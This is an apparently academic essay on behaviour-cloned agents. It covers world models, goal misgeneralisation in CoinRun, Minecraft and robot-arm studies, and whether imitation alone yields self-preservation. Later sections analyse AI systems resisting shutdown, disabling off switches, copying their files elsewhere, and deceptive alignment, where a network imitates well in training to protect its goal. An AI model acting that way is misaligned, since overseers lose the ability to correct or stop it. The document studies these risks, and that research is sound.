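In the proof, the agent must choose between incompatible goals. For example, it may have to pull a lever 100 times, after committing with its first action to either the goal that a door opens at most 40 times or the goal that it opens more than 40 times. A competent agent will choose the more likely outcome. An observer can estimate how often the lever opens the door by changing the number 40 and noting where the agent switches.

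The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the probabilities never change, and the agent can observe the whole state;
- the agent always does the same thing given the same history and goal.

Richens and colleagues proved that we can't infer anything about the probabilities from the behaviour of an agent that is optimal only for goals one step away. This doesn't automatically apply to cloned agents because, although they learn to predict one action at a time, the players they copy may have been pursuing distant goals.

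No cloned agent described so far meets the theorem's conditions. Baker and colleagues' purely cloned Minecraft agent and the NitroGen agent don't take a goal as input. Lifshitz and colleagues' agent does, but it struggles with goals that need intermediate steps, and it sees only part of the Minecraft world at a time. The instructions for Wang and colleagues' robot arm covered only 64 short tasks. The theorem wouldn't cover even a perfect chess clone, because captured pieces don't return and so many positions can't be reached again.

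Cloned agents that fail in these ways may still have a world model, because the theorem's conditions guarantee one, but an agent can have one without meeting them. In an artificial environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals.

Meeting all the conditions would not show that a future clone plans. As Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to choose its actions. A large enough table of responses would satisfy the theorem too. To find out whether a clone uses predictions, researchers would have to combine probing with intervention. In the lava example, before the agent pours the water, they could look for activations that represent the path of rock and alter them to represent lava instead. If the agent then kept the water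 in its bucket, this would be evidence that it pours water because it predicts the path.

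## When demonstrations fit several goals, which one does the agent follow?

A cloned agent that steers towards an outcome may still steer towards a different one from the players it copied, because recordings of people pursuing one goal often fit other goals equally well. Suppose a game character starts in the middle of a corridor and can only walk left or right. In each of 100 recordings, a coin lies at the right-hand end and the player takes ten steps to reach it. One network learns to go right, and another learns to go to the coin. If each gives every recorded key press a probability of 0.99, both get the same score on the training objective:

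$$1000 \times \log 0.99 = -10.05$$

The objective therefore favours neither rule, and a thousand more recordings with the coin on the right would not change that.

### Going right or going to the coin

Which rule the network learns depends on its *inductive biases*, its tendencies to learn some rules more readily than others. In the corridor, these probably favour going right, because training only has to raise one constant in the last layer, whereas going to the coin requires the network to detect the coin first. Learning to go right also leaves little gradient for learning anything else. When the network gives the right key a probability of 0.5, the slope of the loss with respect to that key's logit is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. At a probability of 0.99, the slope is −0.01, a fiftieth of that size.

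Shah, Varma and colleagues write in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that chance factors, such as the random starting weights, also affect which rule training finds. A bias towards simple rules need not favour habits. The AI researcher David Krueger has argued that optimal behaviour can be simpler to learn than human behaviour.

Recordings with the coin elsewhere distinguish the two rules. Suppose we add two recordings in which the coin is at the left end and the player takes ten steps left.

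| Network | Coin on the right (100 recordings) | Coin on the left (2 recordings) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes right with probability 0.99 | −10.05 | −92.10 | −102.15 |
| Goes towards the coin with probability 0.99 | −10.05 | −0.20 | −10.25 |

A network that ignores the coin can improve its total by going right only 98% of the time, but the total is still −98.4. So two recordings are enough to give the coin rule a large advantage.

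The two exceptions do not fully determine which goal the agent follows. The network could memorise them, for instance by recognising a crack in the wall that appears only in those recordings, and go right everywhere else. Varying the coin's position in many recordings makes this harder. If the coin is always the only yellow object, the recordings also fit "go to whatever is yellow", and only recordings with other yellow objects would distinguish that rule from the intended one.

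The corridor example is a case of causal confusion, but unlike the driver that relied on the brake light, the character still looks competent as it walks to the wrong end.

### Wrong goals and incompetence

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent competently pursues a goal other than the intended one in a new situation. For example, if the coin is on the left but the character gets past every obstacle to reach the right-hand end and ignores the coin, the agent's skills have carried over but the intended goal has not. If the character only shuffles back and forth, the agent is incompetent, and this is not goal misgeneralisation.

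Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise with the agent-or-device calculation of Orseau and colleagues. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and the agent explanation still predicts its actions better than the device explanation. In a small grid, one simulated policy walked to where its goal used to be. The negative log probability was 14.1 for the agent explanation and 30 for the device explanation (lower is better). Another policy had memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting point changed. It was classified as a device because the value was 72 for the agent explanation and 69 for the device explanation.

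This definition needs a reward to compare the agent's behaviour with. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't, so it can apply to cloned agents. It requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, which roughly means that it could do so after a little extra training. The agent's behaviour must also fit some other goal and not the intended one. The network need not represent either goal internally. For a clone, somebody must still decide whether the intended goal is what the players were pursuing or what the developers hoped the agent would learn.

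### The standard cases

The best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game in which the character starts on the left and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Agents did this much less often when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels, about the same proportion as the two extra recordings in the corridor.

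To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall. The agent kept going right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall.

More variation was needed in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. The researchers trained agents with the cheese in the upper right corner, then widened the area where it could appear. The agents kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until the area was quite large.

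In another experiment, an agent learned to collect keys for their own sake. It earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce during training. When Langosco and colleagues supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learnt to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a guide often showed it the order. When they replaced the guide with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected more and more penalties, even though the penalties were among its inputs. It still got round obstacles well. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it could no longer navigate competently and got stuck near the top of the map.

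Researchers trained all these agents by reinforcement learning, including the one that followed a guide. It copied the guide's route during play only because doing so had earned reward in training. These cases from 2022 therefore show that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal. The corridor argument also applies to cloning, but a cloned network may resolve the same ambiguity differently.

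One of Shah and colleagues' examples involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model's side of each dialogue contained questions about their values before the answer. The dialogues fit two goals, "ask for what you don't know" and "ask something before you answer". When the researchers gave it 6 + 2, Gopher responded "What's 6?" It handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, so it wasn't just repeating two questions. Gopher picked up the pattern from its prompt, with no change to its weights, so this is only indirect evidence about what training on recordings does.

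### The Minecraft agent and the villager

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of a possible wrong goal in a Minecraft agent. It examines the 250-million-parameter version of the *Video PreTraining* agent after reinforcement learning had taught it to make a diamond pickaxe, so the agent was not trained by behaviour cloning alone.

When it succeeds, the agent takes 3 to 10 minutes to make the pickaxe, but it can look back at only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. To find out how it keeps track of such a long task, Jucys and colleagues examined how much weight the network's attention mechanism gives to earlier frames when choosing an action. The last three or four frames always received a lot of weight, as did a few key-frames further back, such as the moment a dirt block broke or a message announced a new stone pickaxe. The network may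 use the recent frames to track what it is doing now and the key-frames to track which part of the task it has reached, though the researchers call this speculative.

The agent needs its memory. With its memory erased at every step, it barely managed to reach a tree and chop one log, and it crafted nothing. The current screen also contains many clues to the next subtask, such as which tools the character has. So to complete the sequence, the agent may only need to recognise each stage, without representing the final pickaxe.

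Jucys and colleagues then looked for situations in which the agent would go wrong. Because image networks often recognise objects by accompanying features, they tried villagers in brown clothes, who look a little like tree trunks under leaves. In ordinary villages, the agent sometimes attacked such a villager but stopped attacking when the villager ran away. So they held a villager still with four invisible blocks and put leaves and logs above its head. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent killed the villager, which takes about 20 punches.

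They also tried a few other situations:

- They gave the agent an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore, which was worth 20 times as much reward. It chose the tree the first time and the ore the second time.
- They gave it enough logs for a crafting table at the start. On the first try, it picked up the logs in its inventory, dropped them and went to look for trees. It took over 500 further episodes for this to happen again. In most of the others, the agent used the logs and went on with the task.
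- They placed two villagers under leaves, one on each side. In about 100 runs, the agent went to each about half of the time, but it sometimes ignored both and ran to real trees, and once it turned round and left.

Jucys and colleagues ask readers to treat these trials "as anecdotes and not as proof of some mechanism of behavior". The agent acts partly at random, so the same scene can produce different results, and they note that a reliable comparison may need hundreds or thousands of runs. In the trial with the logs, a researcher who had stopped after the first run would have concluded that the agent must gather wood before it can craft. Over several hundred runs, the agent usually skipped the unnecessary step, as an agent pursuing a later goal would, but it may well have learned to do so from reward.

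They also studied only one trained network, which they compare to a biology lab studying a single rat. A network trained from different random starting weights might treat the villager differently.

### A wrong goal or a visual mistake

Jucys and colleagues classify the attack on the villager as goal misgeneralisation, but they also write that the agent mistakes the villager for a tree trunk, which is a different explanation. If the agent still has the goal of collecting wood and misidentifies the villager, the error is in its perception. If it has learnt to hit brown things under leaves, it has a different goal, or just a habit, that usually produces wood.

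Several observations suggest that the agent mistook the villager for a tree. An analysis of which pixels most affect the agent's output suggested that the agent relies more on a tree's leaves than on its trunk when the tree is far away. A picture of the activity in one image-processing layer showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. In one run, the agent opened its inventory after attacking the villager, as it normally does after attacking a tree, although the inventory was empty.

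The agent was also less certain about attacking the villager than about attacking a real tree, which it often does with a probability above 99.99%. In a preliminary trial, the researchers blocked every attack with a probability below 99%. The agent then left the villager alone, chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, though it later got stuck trying to dig through grass.

Another experiment suggests that whatever looks like a tree triggers an attack fairly directly. Jucys and colleagues took the network's activations for an image of a tree, subtracted those for an empty field, and added three times the difference during play. The agent punched empty air. When they subtracted the same amount instead, it did not punch a tree right in front of it. Changing whether the network represented a tree as present thus changed whether the agent attacked. However, adding the difference also damaged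 the agent's other abilities, so it may have changed more than the representation of a tree.

The villager case doesn't fit Shah and colleagues' definition well. They look for examples in which the agent does nearly as well as possible at the unintended goal, and an agent that kills the villager in 30% of episodes isn't very competent at pursuing villagers. A visual mistake is more likely, but the evidence doesn't rule out a habit of hitting whatever looks like a trunk.

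Those two explanations predict different behaviour once the punches produce no wood. An agent seeking wood should give up sooner on a trunk that yields nothing, provided it has learnt how long a log takes to break. In one recorded episode, the agent punched the villager for a few seconds and then looked up to chop the real logs above. It may have given up, or it may have punched the villager for as long as players usually hit a log. Many runs with an unbreakable trunk would help to decide between the two explanations.

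The study also does not show whether the confusion came from cloning or from the later rewards. Running the purely cloned version in the same scene would be a simple test.

### Robot arms with conflicting cues

Robotics offers more direct tests of imitation. The robot policies in these tests start from networks pretrained on images and language, then learn to act from demonstrations without reward. Reward therefore doesn't confound the results, but the policies also bring in knowledge from pretraining.

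Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, set up almost the same conflict as in the corridor. They fine-tuned π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, on two sets of demonstrations. In one set, the camera was always in position A and the instruction was always C. In the other, the camera was in position B and the instruction was D. When they gave instruction D with the camera in position A, the robot carried out C.

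They also worked out how strongly two such factors are linked. Suppose a dataset consists of two equally large parts that share no camera positions and no tasks, and that the two factors vary independently within each part. The link, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety (entropy, in bits) of camera positions and tasks within both parts. If each part has one camera position and one task, $C$ is 0 and the link is 1, so the camera position reveals the task completely. If each part has four equally common camera positions and four equally common tasks, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, $C$ is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. Camera positions that occur in both parts can weaken it further. This explains why a large collection of narrow datasets can still teach the wrong rule. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise notes that more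 data helps only if it adds the relevant variation.

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the newer model π0.5 on 500 demonstrations of each of ten tasks, then swapped the positions of the target and another object. The robot grasped the target in its new place in only 3 of 18 attempts. It may have reached for the target more often than that, because the measure didn't distinguish a failed grasp of the right object from a reach for the wrong one. When they left the objects in place and named a different one in the instruction, the robot still reached for the original object in all ten attempts.

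This looks like the CoinRun result, with "go to the usual place" instead of "go right", but the robot may instead be replaying a memorised movement. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, report behaviour that fits replay better. When they removed the target bottle, the robot went to the usual spot and grasped at the air. When they put a can of soup there, it took the soup. A robot whose goal was to hold the bottle would have no reason to close its gripper when the bottle was gone. It could still be pursuing a place, and blocking its usual path would test this by showing whether it finds another.

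*LTM* (2026) gives the clearest sign of an unintended target. A robot running π0.5 had to move a specified number of objects out of a box. Without a memory, it succeeded in only 11% of attempts, and tended to keep going until the number of objects left was close to the average left in the demonstrations. So it seemed to work towards a familiar final scene, regardless of the instruction. With a memory added, success rose to 83%. A robot without a memory can't keep track of how many objects it has moved, so the usual final scene was the best guide available to it. By Shah and colleagues' definition, this may therefore be a lack of ability and not a wrong goal.

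### Measuring preferences across many training histories

Each robot experiment tests only one or a few conflicts. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) show how such conflicts could be studied systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in small mazes. Each agent learnt to pursue one object, such as a red cross, and most then trained on a second. They tested every agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. They ran each agent 100 times per pair and counted how often it reached each object first.

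They then checked whether an agent's choices fitted a single ranking. Each object $A$ gets a score $s_A$, and the agent should prefer it to object $B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time, the second over the third 73%, and the first over the third 88%. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.7% of the remaining ones, even though the agents had never had to choose between such pairs in training.

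Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an earlier maze test. Their agent had learnt to go to a yellow line, and when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it took the gem 89% of the time. The preference therefore seems to depend on the particular objects or networks, so researchers would have to measure it in a cloned agent too.

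Agents trained on one object and then on a second often still valued features of the first, even features that the second lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learnt less about the second object's new features. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. They fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, but it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages well. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order mattered less than which objects the training included.

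These results come from reinforcement learning in simple mazes, with one type of network and one training run per history, but the same design would suit cloned agents. Researchers could write programs that each pursue a known object, clone them, and then offer the clones pairs of new objects. Cloning in two stages would resemble the training of Baker and colleagues' agent, which learnt first from general play and then from house-building, and would show whether aims from general play survive the second stage.

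For a clone's preferences to match those of the demonstrators, the demonstrators would have to share a goal. Suppose 70% of players always go to crosses and 30% always go to rings. A perfect clone, offered both, would choose the cross 70% of the time, which corresponds to a difference in scores of 0.85. It would appear to have a mild preference for crosses, although every player it copied always chose the same shape.

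## Are there good arguments that imitation alone would produce a drive for self-preservation?

A cloned agent can make no further progress towards its goal once it is switched off, whatever that goal is. This is the core of the best-known argument that AI systems will protect themselves. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, traces the argument to a 2008 paper in which Steve Omohundro reasoned from microeconomics. Omohundro expected efficient goal-directed systems to seek four things whatever their main goal was: to become more efficient, to gain resources, to protect their goal from changes, and to avoid being shut down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated this as the instrumental convergence thesis. An *instrumental goal* is one that an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Bostrom paired the thesis with the claim that intelligence and final goals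 are largely independent, so even a very capable system with a mundane goal could pursue these instrumental goals.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 survey, repeats an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an agent has to fetch coffee. It can't deliver the coffee if someone stops it on the way, so even this agent has a reason to keep running. The argument doesn't assume any fear of death, but it does need three things:

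- a goal that shutdown would frustrate;
- a model of the world in which shutdown can happen and affects the goal;
- an available action that makes shutdown less likely.

A participant in an online forum illustrated this with a chess program. An ordinary chess program searches a tree of possible moves that contains only chess positions, so it can't take into account that being switched off might make it lose the game. The participant imagined adding a state in which the program is switched off and an action that prevents this. Even many of the simplest search algorithms would then choose that action.

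Suppose the program wins 80% of the games it finishes, and its operator switches it off in 10% of games, which counts as a loss. If it ignores the operator, it wins 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of games. If it can prevent shutdown without hurting its play, it wins 80%. If preventing shutdown used up a move and lowered the win rate to 75%, the program would still win more often than by ignoring the operator. But if the operator switched it off in only 5% of games, it would win 76% by ignoring the operator, so it would leave the switch alone. The incentive therefore depends on how likely shutdown is and how much preventing it lowers the win rate.

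A programmer could remove the incentive here by deducting points for that action. This is much harder for a system that acts through key presses or words, because no single output is labelled "prevent shutdown". Chin adds that persistence makes an agent useful on long projects, but that a persistent agent may also treat a shutdown command as another obstacle.

All three conditions can hold for a game character. A clone that steers towards diamonds, predicts that lava would kill its character and can walk round the lava has a reason to keep the character alive. The conditions are harder to meet for the AI system itself. The Doom agent with three movement buttons, for example, can't affect the computer it runs on.

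### Agents that are not optimal

The chess program always picks the best move it can find, but trained agents often do not. Turner and others first showed that, in certain environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that stays alive and keeps its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) then extended the argument to trained agents that often choose badly.

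Their example is a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, because there are two kinds of fruit.

The agent doesn't have to choose the best outcome for this to work. It is enough that changing its settings can redirect it. Let $\theta$ be the setting that steers the agent, such as a reward function, $A$ the smaller set of outcomes (death) and $B$ the larger set (fruit). A decision procedure is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if there is a rearrangement $\phi$ of the values such that, for every $\theta$,

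$$p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta) \;\Rightarrow\; p(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta) > p(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set. Turner and Tadepalli proved that at least as many rearranged settings then favour $B$ as favour $A$. If $n$ different rearrangements work and all lead to distinct settings, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$. In Pac-Man there are two, swapping death with the cherry and swapping death with the apple.

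A procedure that chooses death whatever the setting is not retargetable. An agent can also fail to be retargetable because it lacks skill. In the Atari adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an early reinforcement learning algorithm called DQN never learnt to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for the items could send it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power.

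They analysed planning and reinforcement learning, and suggest only that the results might somehow apply to other kinds of training. Whether cloning meets their condition depends on what we count as the setting. Suppose it is the set of recordings, and that 60% of players run into the ghost, 30% eat the cherry and 10% eat the apple. A perfect clone reproduces these shares. If we assign the three percentages to the three outcomes in all six possible ways, the clone survives more often than it dies in four of them. Cloning therefore meets the condition in this example. But we can infer very little from this about a particular clone, because we know which recordings it learnt from. Here most players died, so the clone usually dies too.

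A finished clone with fixed weights and no goal input has no setting to change, so the theorem does not apply to it. The Minecraft agent of Lifshitz and colleagues does have such a setting, which is the goal that users supply. If it were good at reaching many different goals that require a living character, most of those goals would lead it to keep the character alive. However, it often fails at goals with intermediate steps. Its goals are also scenes from Minecraft, and none of them depends on protecting the program itself.

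### The debate about the Minecraft imitator

In the 2022 forum debate, one participant predicted that an AI trained on hours of Minecraft footage would only act as though it was playing Minecraft, however much computing power it had. It wouldn't think of stopping its creators from switching it off so it could keep playing, because that idea would be outside anything it had learnt to model. The participant compared it to the image generator DALL-E, which doesn't want to generate images and so has no reason to mind being stopped.

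Another participant listed several ways this could fail, including that playing Minecraft well may be simpler to learn than playing it as people do. The participant's example was AlphaStar, but it was rewarded for winning after it had imitated people, so it doesn't show that cloning alone would have the same effect. A network that played better than the people it was trained on would score worse on the cloning objective, which also rewards reproducing their mistakes.

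The participant also argued that a better model of the world is more likely to include people, the AI itself and what the AI would lose by being turned off. This is plausible for a language model, whose training text discusses all three, but gameplay recordings contain much less about them. Another commenter replied that people live entirely inside the universe and still wonder whether something outside controls it, and that Minecraft gives more clues about its creator than the universe does. A network could learn from such clues, but the training objective rewards this only if it helps to predict key presses. Knowing about the computer on which the network will later run doesn't help to predict the key presses in existing recordings.

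AI systems are also increasingly connected to the internet and the real world, which would give them ways to prevent shutdown. An agent with a full keyboard might even be able to leave the game window. But being able to prevent shutdown doesn't give an agent a reason to do so.

The participant expected some combination of a learnt goal, a richer model and outside connections. These match the three conditions of the instrumental argument, so the disagreement is about whether imitation can supply all three at once. The participant also said that developers will want AI that does better than people. That is probably true, but if they add reward to achieve it, the result no longer comes from imitation alone. The participant also claimed that even an AI that only outputs what the footage would show could be catastrophic if it were capable enough, but did not explain how.

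### Three routes from imitation to self-preservation

The arguments describe different processes, which need different things from the training:

| Route | Why the system would protect itself | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | People protect themselves, and the system does what they do | Demonstrations of self-protection, and a situation that resembles them |
| Inference from a learnt goal | Shutdown would stop it from reaching the goal | A goal, a model of shutdown and a way to prevent it |
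| An inner process | Part of the network has its own aim, and imitates people only while this serves the aim | Training that produces such a part and doesn't remove it |

### Copying people who protect themselves

Copying people is the least demanding route to self-preservation, because the system doesn't need a goal of its own or to understand that shutdown would frustrate one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025) expect AI trained on human text to absorb the full range of human goals, including self-preservation. A language model learns to continue texts by many kinds of people, and its prompt tends to make it imitate one kind. Bengio and colleagues point out that many of these people, in the AI's position, might want to preserve themselves and might deceive others to do it.

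The text that language models learn to imitate includes arguments about AI and self-preservation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a 2023 study, traced the outputs of language models to the training texts that influenced them most. For a query about superintelligence, one influential text described a robot that is sent for coffee and disables its own off switch. The researchers concluded that imitation explained the role-playing they had observed, without assuming that the models were planning. So a language model may produce reasoning about instrumental goals because people have written it down, not because the model has a goal that shutdown would keep it from achieving.

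Gameplay recordings offer much less to copy. Suppose a multiplayer server announces that it will shut down in one minute, and the recorded players put their belongings in a chest and say goodbye. A clone would probably learn to do the same, but neither action prevents the shutdown.

The most detailed defence of imitation is Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (AI Magazine, 2025), which argues that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An AI that gained such control and accepted human extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

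In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one commenter objected that nobody has gained total control because nobody was able to, which doesn't show that nobody would want it. Another replied that most people have little use for wealth beyond a certain point and acquire power gradually, and that a good imitator would do the same. The first answered that people gain power slowly because their ability is limited, not their desire. This is a good objection to the half of the argument about wanting total control. The claim that few people would accept extinction holds up better, although it too is a guess about how people would act in a position nobody has been in.

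The objection matters more if imitators can become much more powerful than the people they copy. Bengio and colleagues think they can, because an AI can learn from almost everything people have written, work much faster than a person, and run as millions of copies that share information. Such an AI could reach situations that no demonstrator faced, where good imitation is hardest to guarantee.

Another commenter pointed out that some people do call for mass death. The reply was that such groups can't afford to train the most powerful models. But a model trained by someone else could still imitate them, since their writing may be in its training text and a prompt could evoke it.

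Even if Cohen and Hutter are right about extinction, their argument doesn't rule out self-preservation. People run from fires, hide from attackers and plead for their lives. By the same reasoning, an imitator that never protected itself in a comparable situation would be easy to distinguish from a person. Whether it would resist being shut down depends on whether shutdown is a comparable situation. Someone typing at a computer doesn't die when the conversation ends, so an imitator of that person might say goodbye. But if the prompt describes the shutdown as the writer's death, imitation could produce resistance.

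Cohen and Hutter also rebut six arguments that imitation could be dangerous, which they restate in their own words. In one, which they attribute to the essayist Gwern Branwen, a model trained to imitate text comes to treat its recent output as part of an origin story about a superintelligent AI. It then continues the story as it expects the story to go, with the AI taking over the world and causing human extinction. According to Cohen and Hutter, Branwen considers this plausible enough to discuss but not likely.

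They reply that there is no reason a model would adopt this story unless someone deliberately starts it. Even then, the human authors it imitates don't know how to take over the world, so they couldn't write a plan that works. If you wrote such a story in a document connected to the internet, your character's actions would not conquer anything.

This argument is convincing for world conquest but much weaker for self-preservation. An author who knows some programming can easily write a scene in which an AI copies its files to another computer, and include the exact command. If a model imitating that scene has its output sent to a real terminal, the command might work. A story about self-preservation also needs less deliberate setup, because a developer who tells a language model that it is an AI and will be replaced has already supplied the beginning of one.

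### Inferring self-preservation from a learnt goal

Krueger's argument starts from the idea that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would". In Cohen and Hutter's version, an imitator will at some point model certain human actions as achieving X optimally, because that is the simplest description of them. It will then pursue X optimally in similar situations, which typically involves gaining control over humanity. Preventing its own shutdown would be a much smaller step of the same kind.

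Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all its data, and a model that acts like a person in most situations but optimally in a few special ones would be oddly complicated. The exception would be a dataset in which every action was optimal, but people can't recognise optimal actions well enough to compile one. And if "optimal" means taking over the world to be sure of success, no human has ever behaved optimally. An AI clever enough to take over should also be clever enough to notice that humans don't act this way.

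The chess network that Karvonen studied supports this reply, because it apparently predicted weak moves in games that looked like beginners' games. The reply is less convincing for narrow recordings. In the corridor with the coin, players walk straight to the coin, which is optimal, and the recordings don't show how they would react to a threat of shutdown. Some demonstrators are also programs that search for the best action, as in Ross and colleagues' Mario experiment. A clone might then learn a goal that it pursues more consistently than people would. But it would have no reason to resist shutdown unless it had learnt that shutdown exists and could stop it from achieving that goal.

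In 2023, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if an imitator can simulate people who work out how to achieve their ends, then it contains that ability somewhere. As Cohen and Hutter state the argument, the part of the network that plans will probably find that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over humans, and will do so.

They object that the argument confuses two kinds of planning. People plan reasonably well but somewhat lazily, and an imitator only needs to reproduce that kind of planning, not search through everything the universe's resources could achieve.

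Their other reply is that a planner only takes in a goal, a set of available actions and a model of their effects, and outputs a plan. Suppose it works out which emails and bank transfers would get a batch of computers manufactured. This changes values in the computer's memory, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails and makes the transfers. The argument gives no reason why the rest of the network would do that.

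This works against a planner with its own goals, but not against the plans of the person the network imitates. Suppose the network predicts what an office worker would type next, and a program sends those key presses to a real email account. If the simulated worker decides to email a colleague, the email goes out. If the network simulated someone who wanted to avoid being shut down, the program would carry out that person's plan too. The danger would then come from copying a person's aim, and the ability to plan would make the copy more effective.

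### An inner process with aims of its own

Hubinger and colleagues described a possibility called *deceptive alignment* in 2019. In the version that Cohen and Hutter discuss, two kinds of network fit the recordings equally well. One works out what a person would do and outputs it. The other contains a goal-directed part with a model of the world in which it is running on a computer, training changes the network's weights if it imitates badly, and its outputs will affect the world after training. This part makes the network imitate people well during training so that its own weights, and therefore its aim, stay unchanged, and then pursues that aim after training.

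An inner part that protects itself against retraining would be preserving itself from the start, and would be very hard to detect from behaviour during training. But Cohen and Hutter point out that Hubinger and colleagues argued only that such a part might arise, and that their examples concerned reinforcement learning, not imitation.

Cohen and Hutter have two further replies. The first is that the inner part exists only because it helps the network predict, and everything it does during training affects only the calculation of the next prediction. It may contain a lot of information about the outside world, since it has to predict people. But to treat its outputs as actions in that world, it would also have to model effects it has never observed. A simpler model, in which its actions affect only the calculation, fits its observations equally well. The second is that it doesn't need to represent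 itself as continuing to exist after the next change to the weights.

This point is stronger for a game clone than for a language model. Some text describes how developers train AI systems and what happens to the systems' outputs afterwards, so a network trained on text could learn these facts without observing them. Cohen and Hutter can answer that the network must still take an extra step to connect these facts with its own outputs. The argument from simplicity doesn't settle how readily a network takes that step, which is a question about generalisation.

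The other reply is that the scheming part of the network couldn't protect its weights from training. To imitate people in training, the network needs a part that works out what they would do. The scheming part's only useful job is then to approve the result every time. A component that always outputs "yes" would do this equally well, and training would improve predictions more by using the scheming part's weights for something else.

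If the two parts share weights, Cohen and Hutter expect the scheming ability to fade. They compare this to a network trained to recognise the subjects of pictures and the artists of songs. If its developers stop training it on songs, it gradually gets worse at recognising artists. They admit this argument depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

One possible answer is that a useless part of the network could take a long time to fade. Once the network predicts the recordings well, the gradients of the loss are small, so training might leave that part largely intact. But it is also hard to see how the part would arise, because the cloning objective doesn't favour building it if its scheming never improves a prediction.

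In Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, the inner process aims to predict well. Good prediction sometimes involves deciding what to pay attention to, and the process makes these decisions to improve its accuracy. It might then seize control of humanity to get more resources for predicting. Cohen and Hutter reply that the next prediction is a very short-term goal, and that this process too would have no reason to think its choices affect anything outside the calculation.

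A participant in the forum discussion made a related argument about an AI that answers questions about the future. They suggested that, to be accurate, it might steer the world towards a future in which its answers come true, and preserve itself or similar systems in the process. This argument doesn't apply well to behaviour cloning, because the right answer is already in the recording when the network makes its prediction. DAgger is slightly different, since the clone's play influences which situations the demonstrator labels next, but each round of training still only adjusts the network to fit the labels it has been given.

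The remaining argument, and the most exotic, comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A predictor might consider the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and will insert a well-timed error to gain influence over our world. If the predictor believes this, it will output the error. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick out our world from many possible ones, and that a hypothesis that picks out our world without involving them is simpler. Christiano considers the scenario possible rather than likely for the AI that people will build.

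In the dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, one side makes an empirical objection to all these inner agents, arguing that language models became much more intelligent from GPT-2 to GPT-4 without looking any more like an agent forced to predict text. The extra intelligence seems to have gone directly into prediction. This counts against the idea that better prediction soon requires an inner agent, but it is weak evidence against deceptive alignment, since a deceptive network would look the same from outside.

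### When a predictor leaves the off switch alone

Another argument, also made on a forum, gives a positive reason to expect some imitators not to resist shutdown. The example is an agent playing an Atari game for a high score. In 1% of games, a supervisor presses a button that stops the agent and sets its reward to zero. The agent can disconnect the button at any time without penalty. An agent trained to maximise reward would learn to disconnect it as soon as possible.

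A return-conditioned clone need not behave this way. If the players who got high scores rarely disconnected the button, a clone asked for a high score will rarely disconnect it, even though doing so would slightly improve its chances of getting one.

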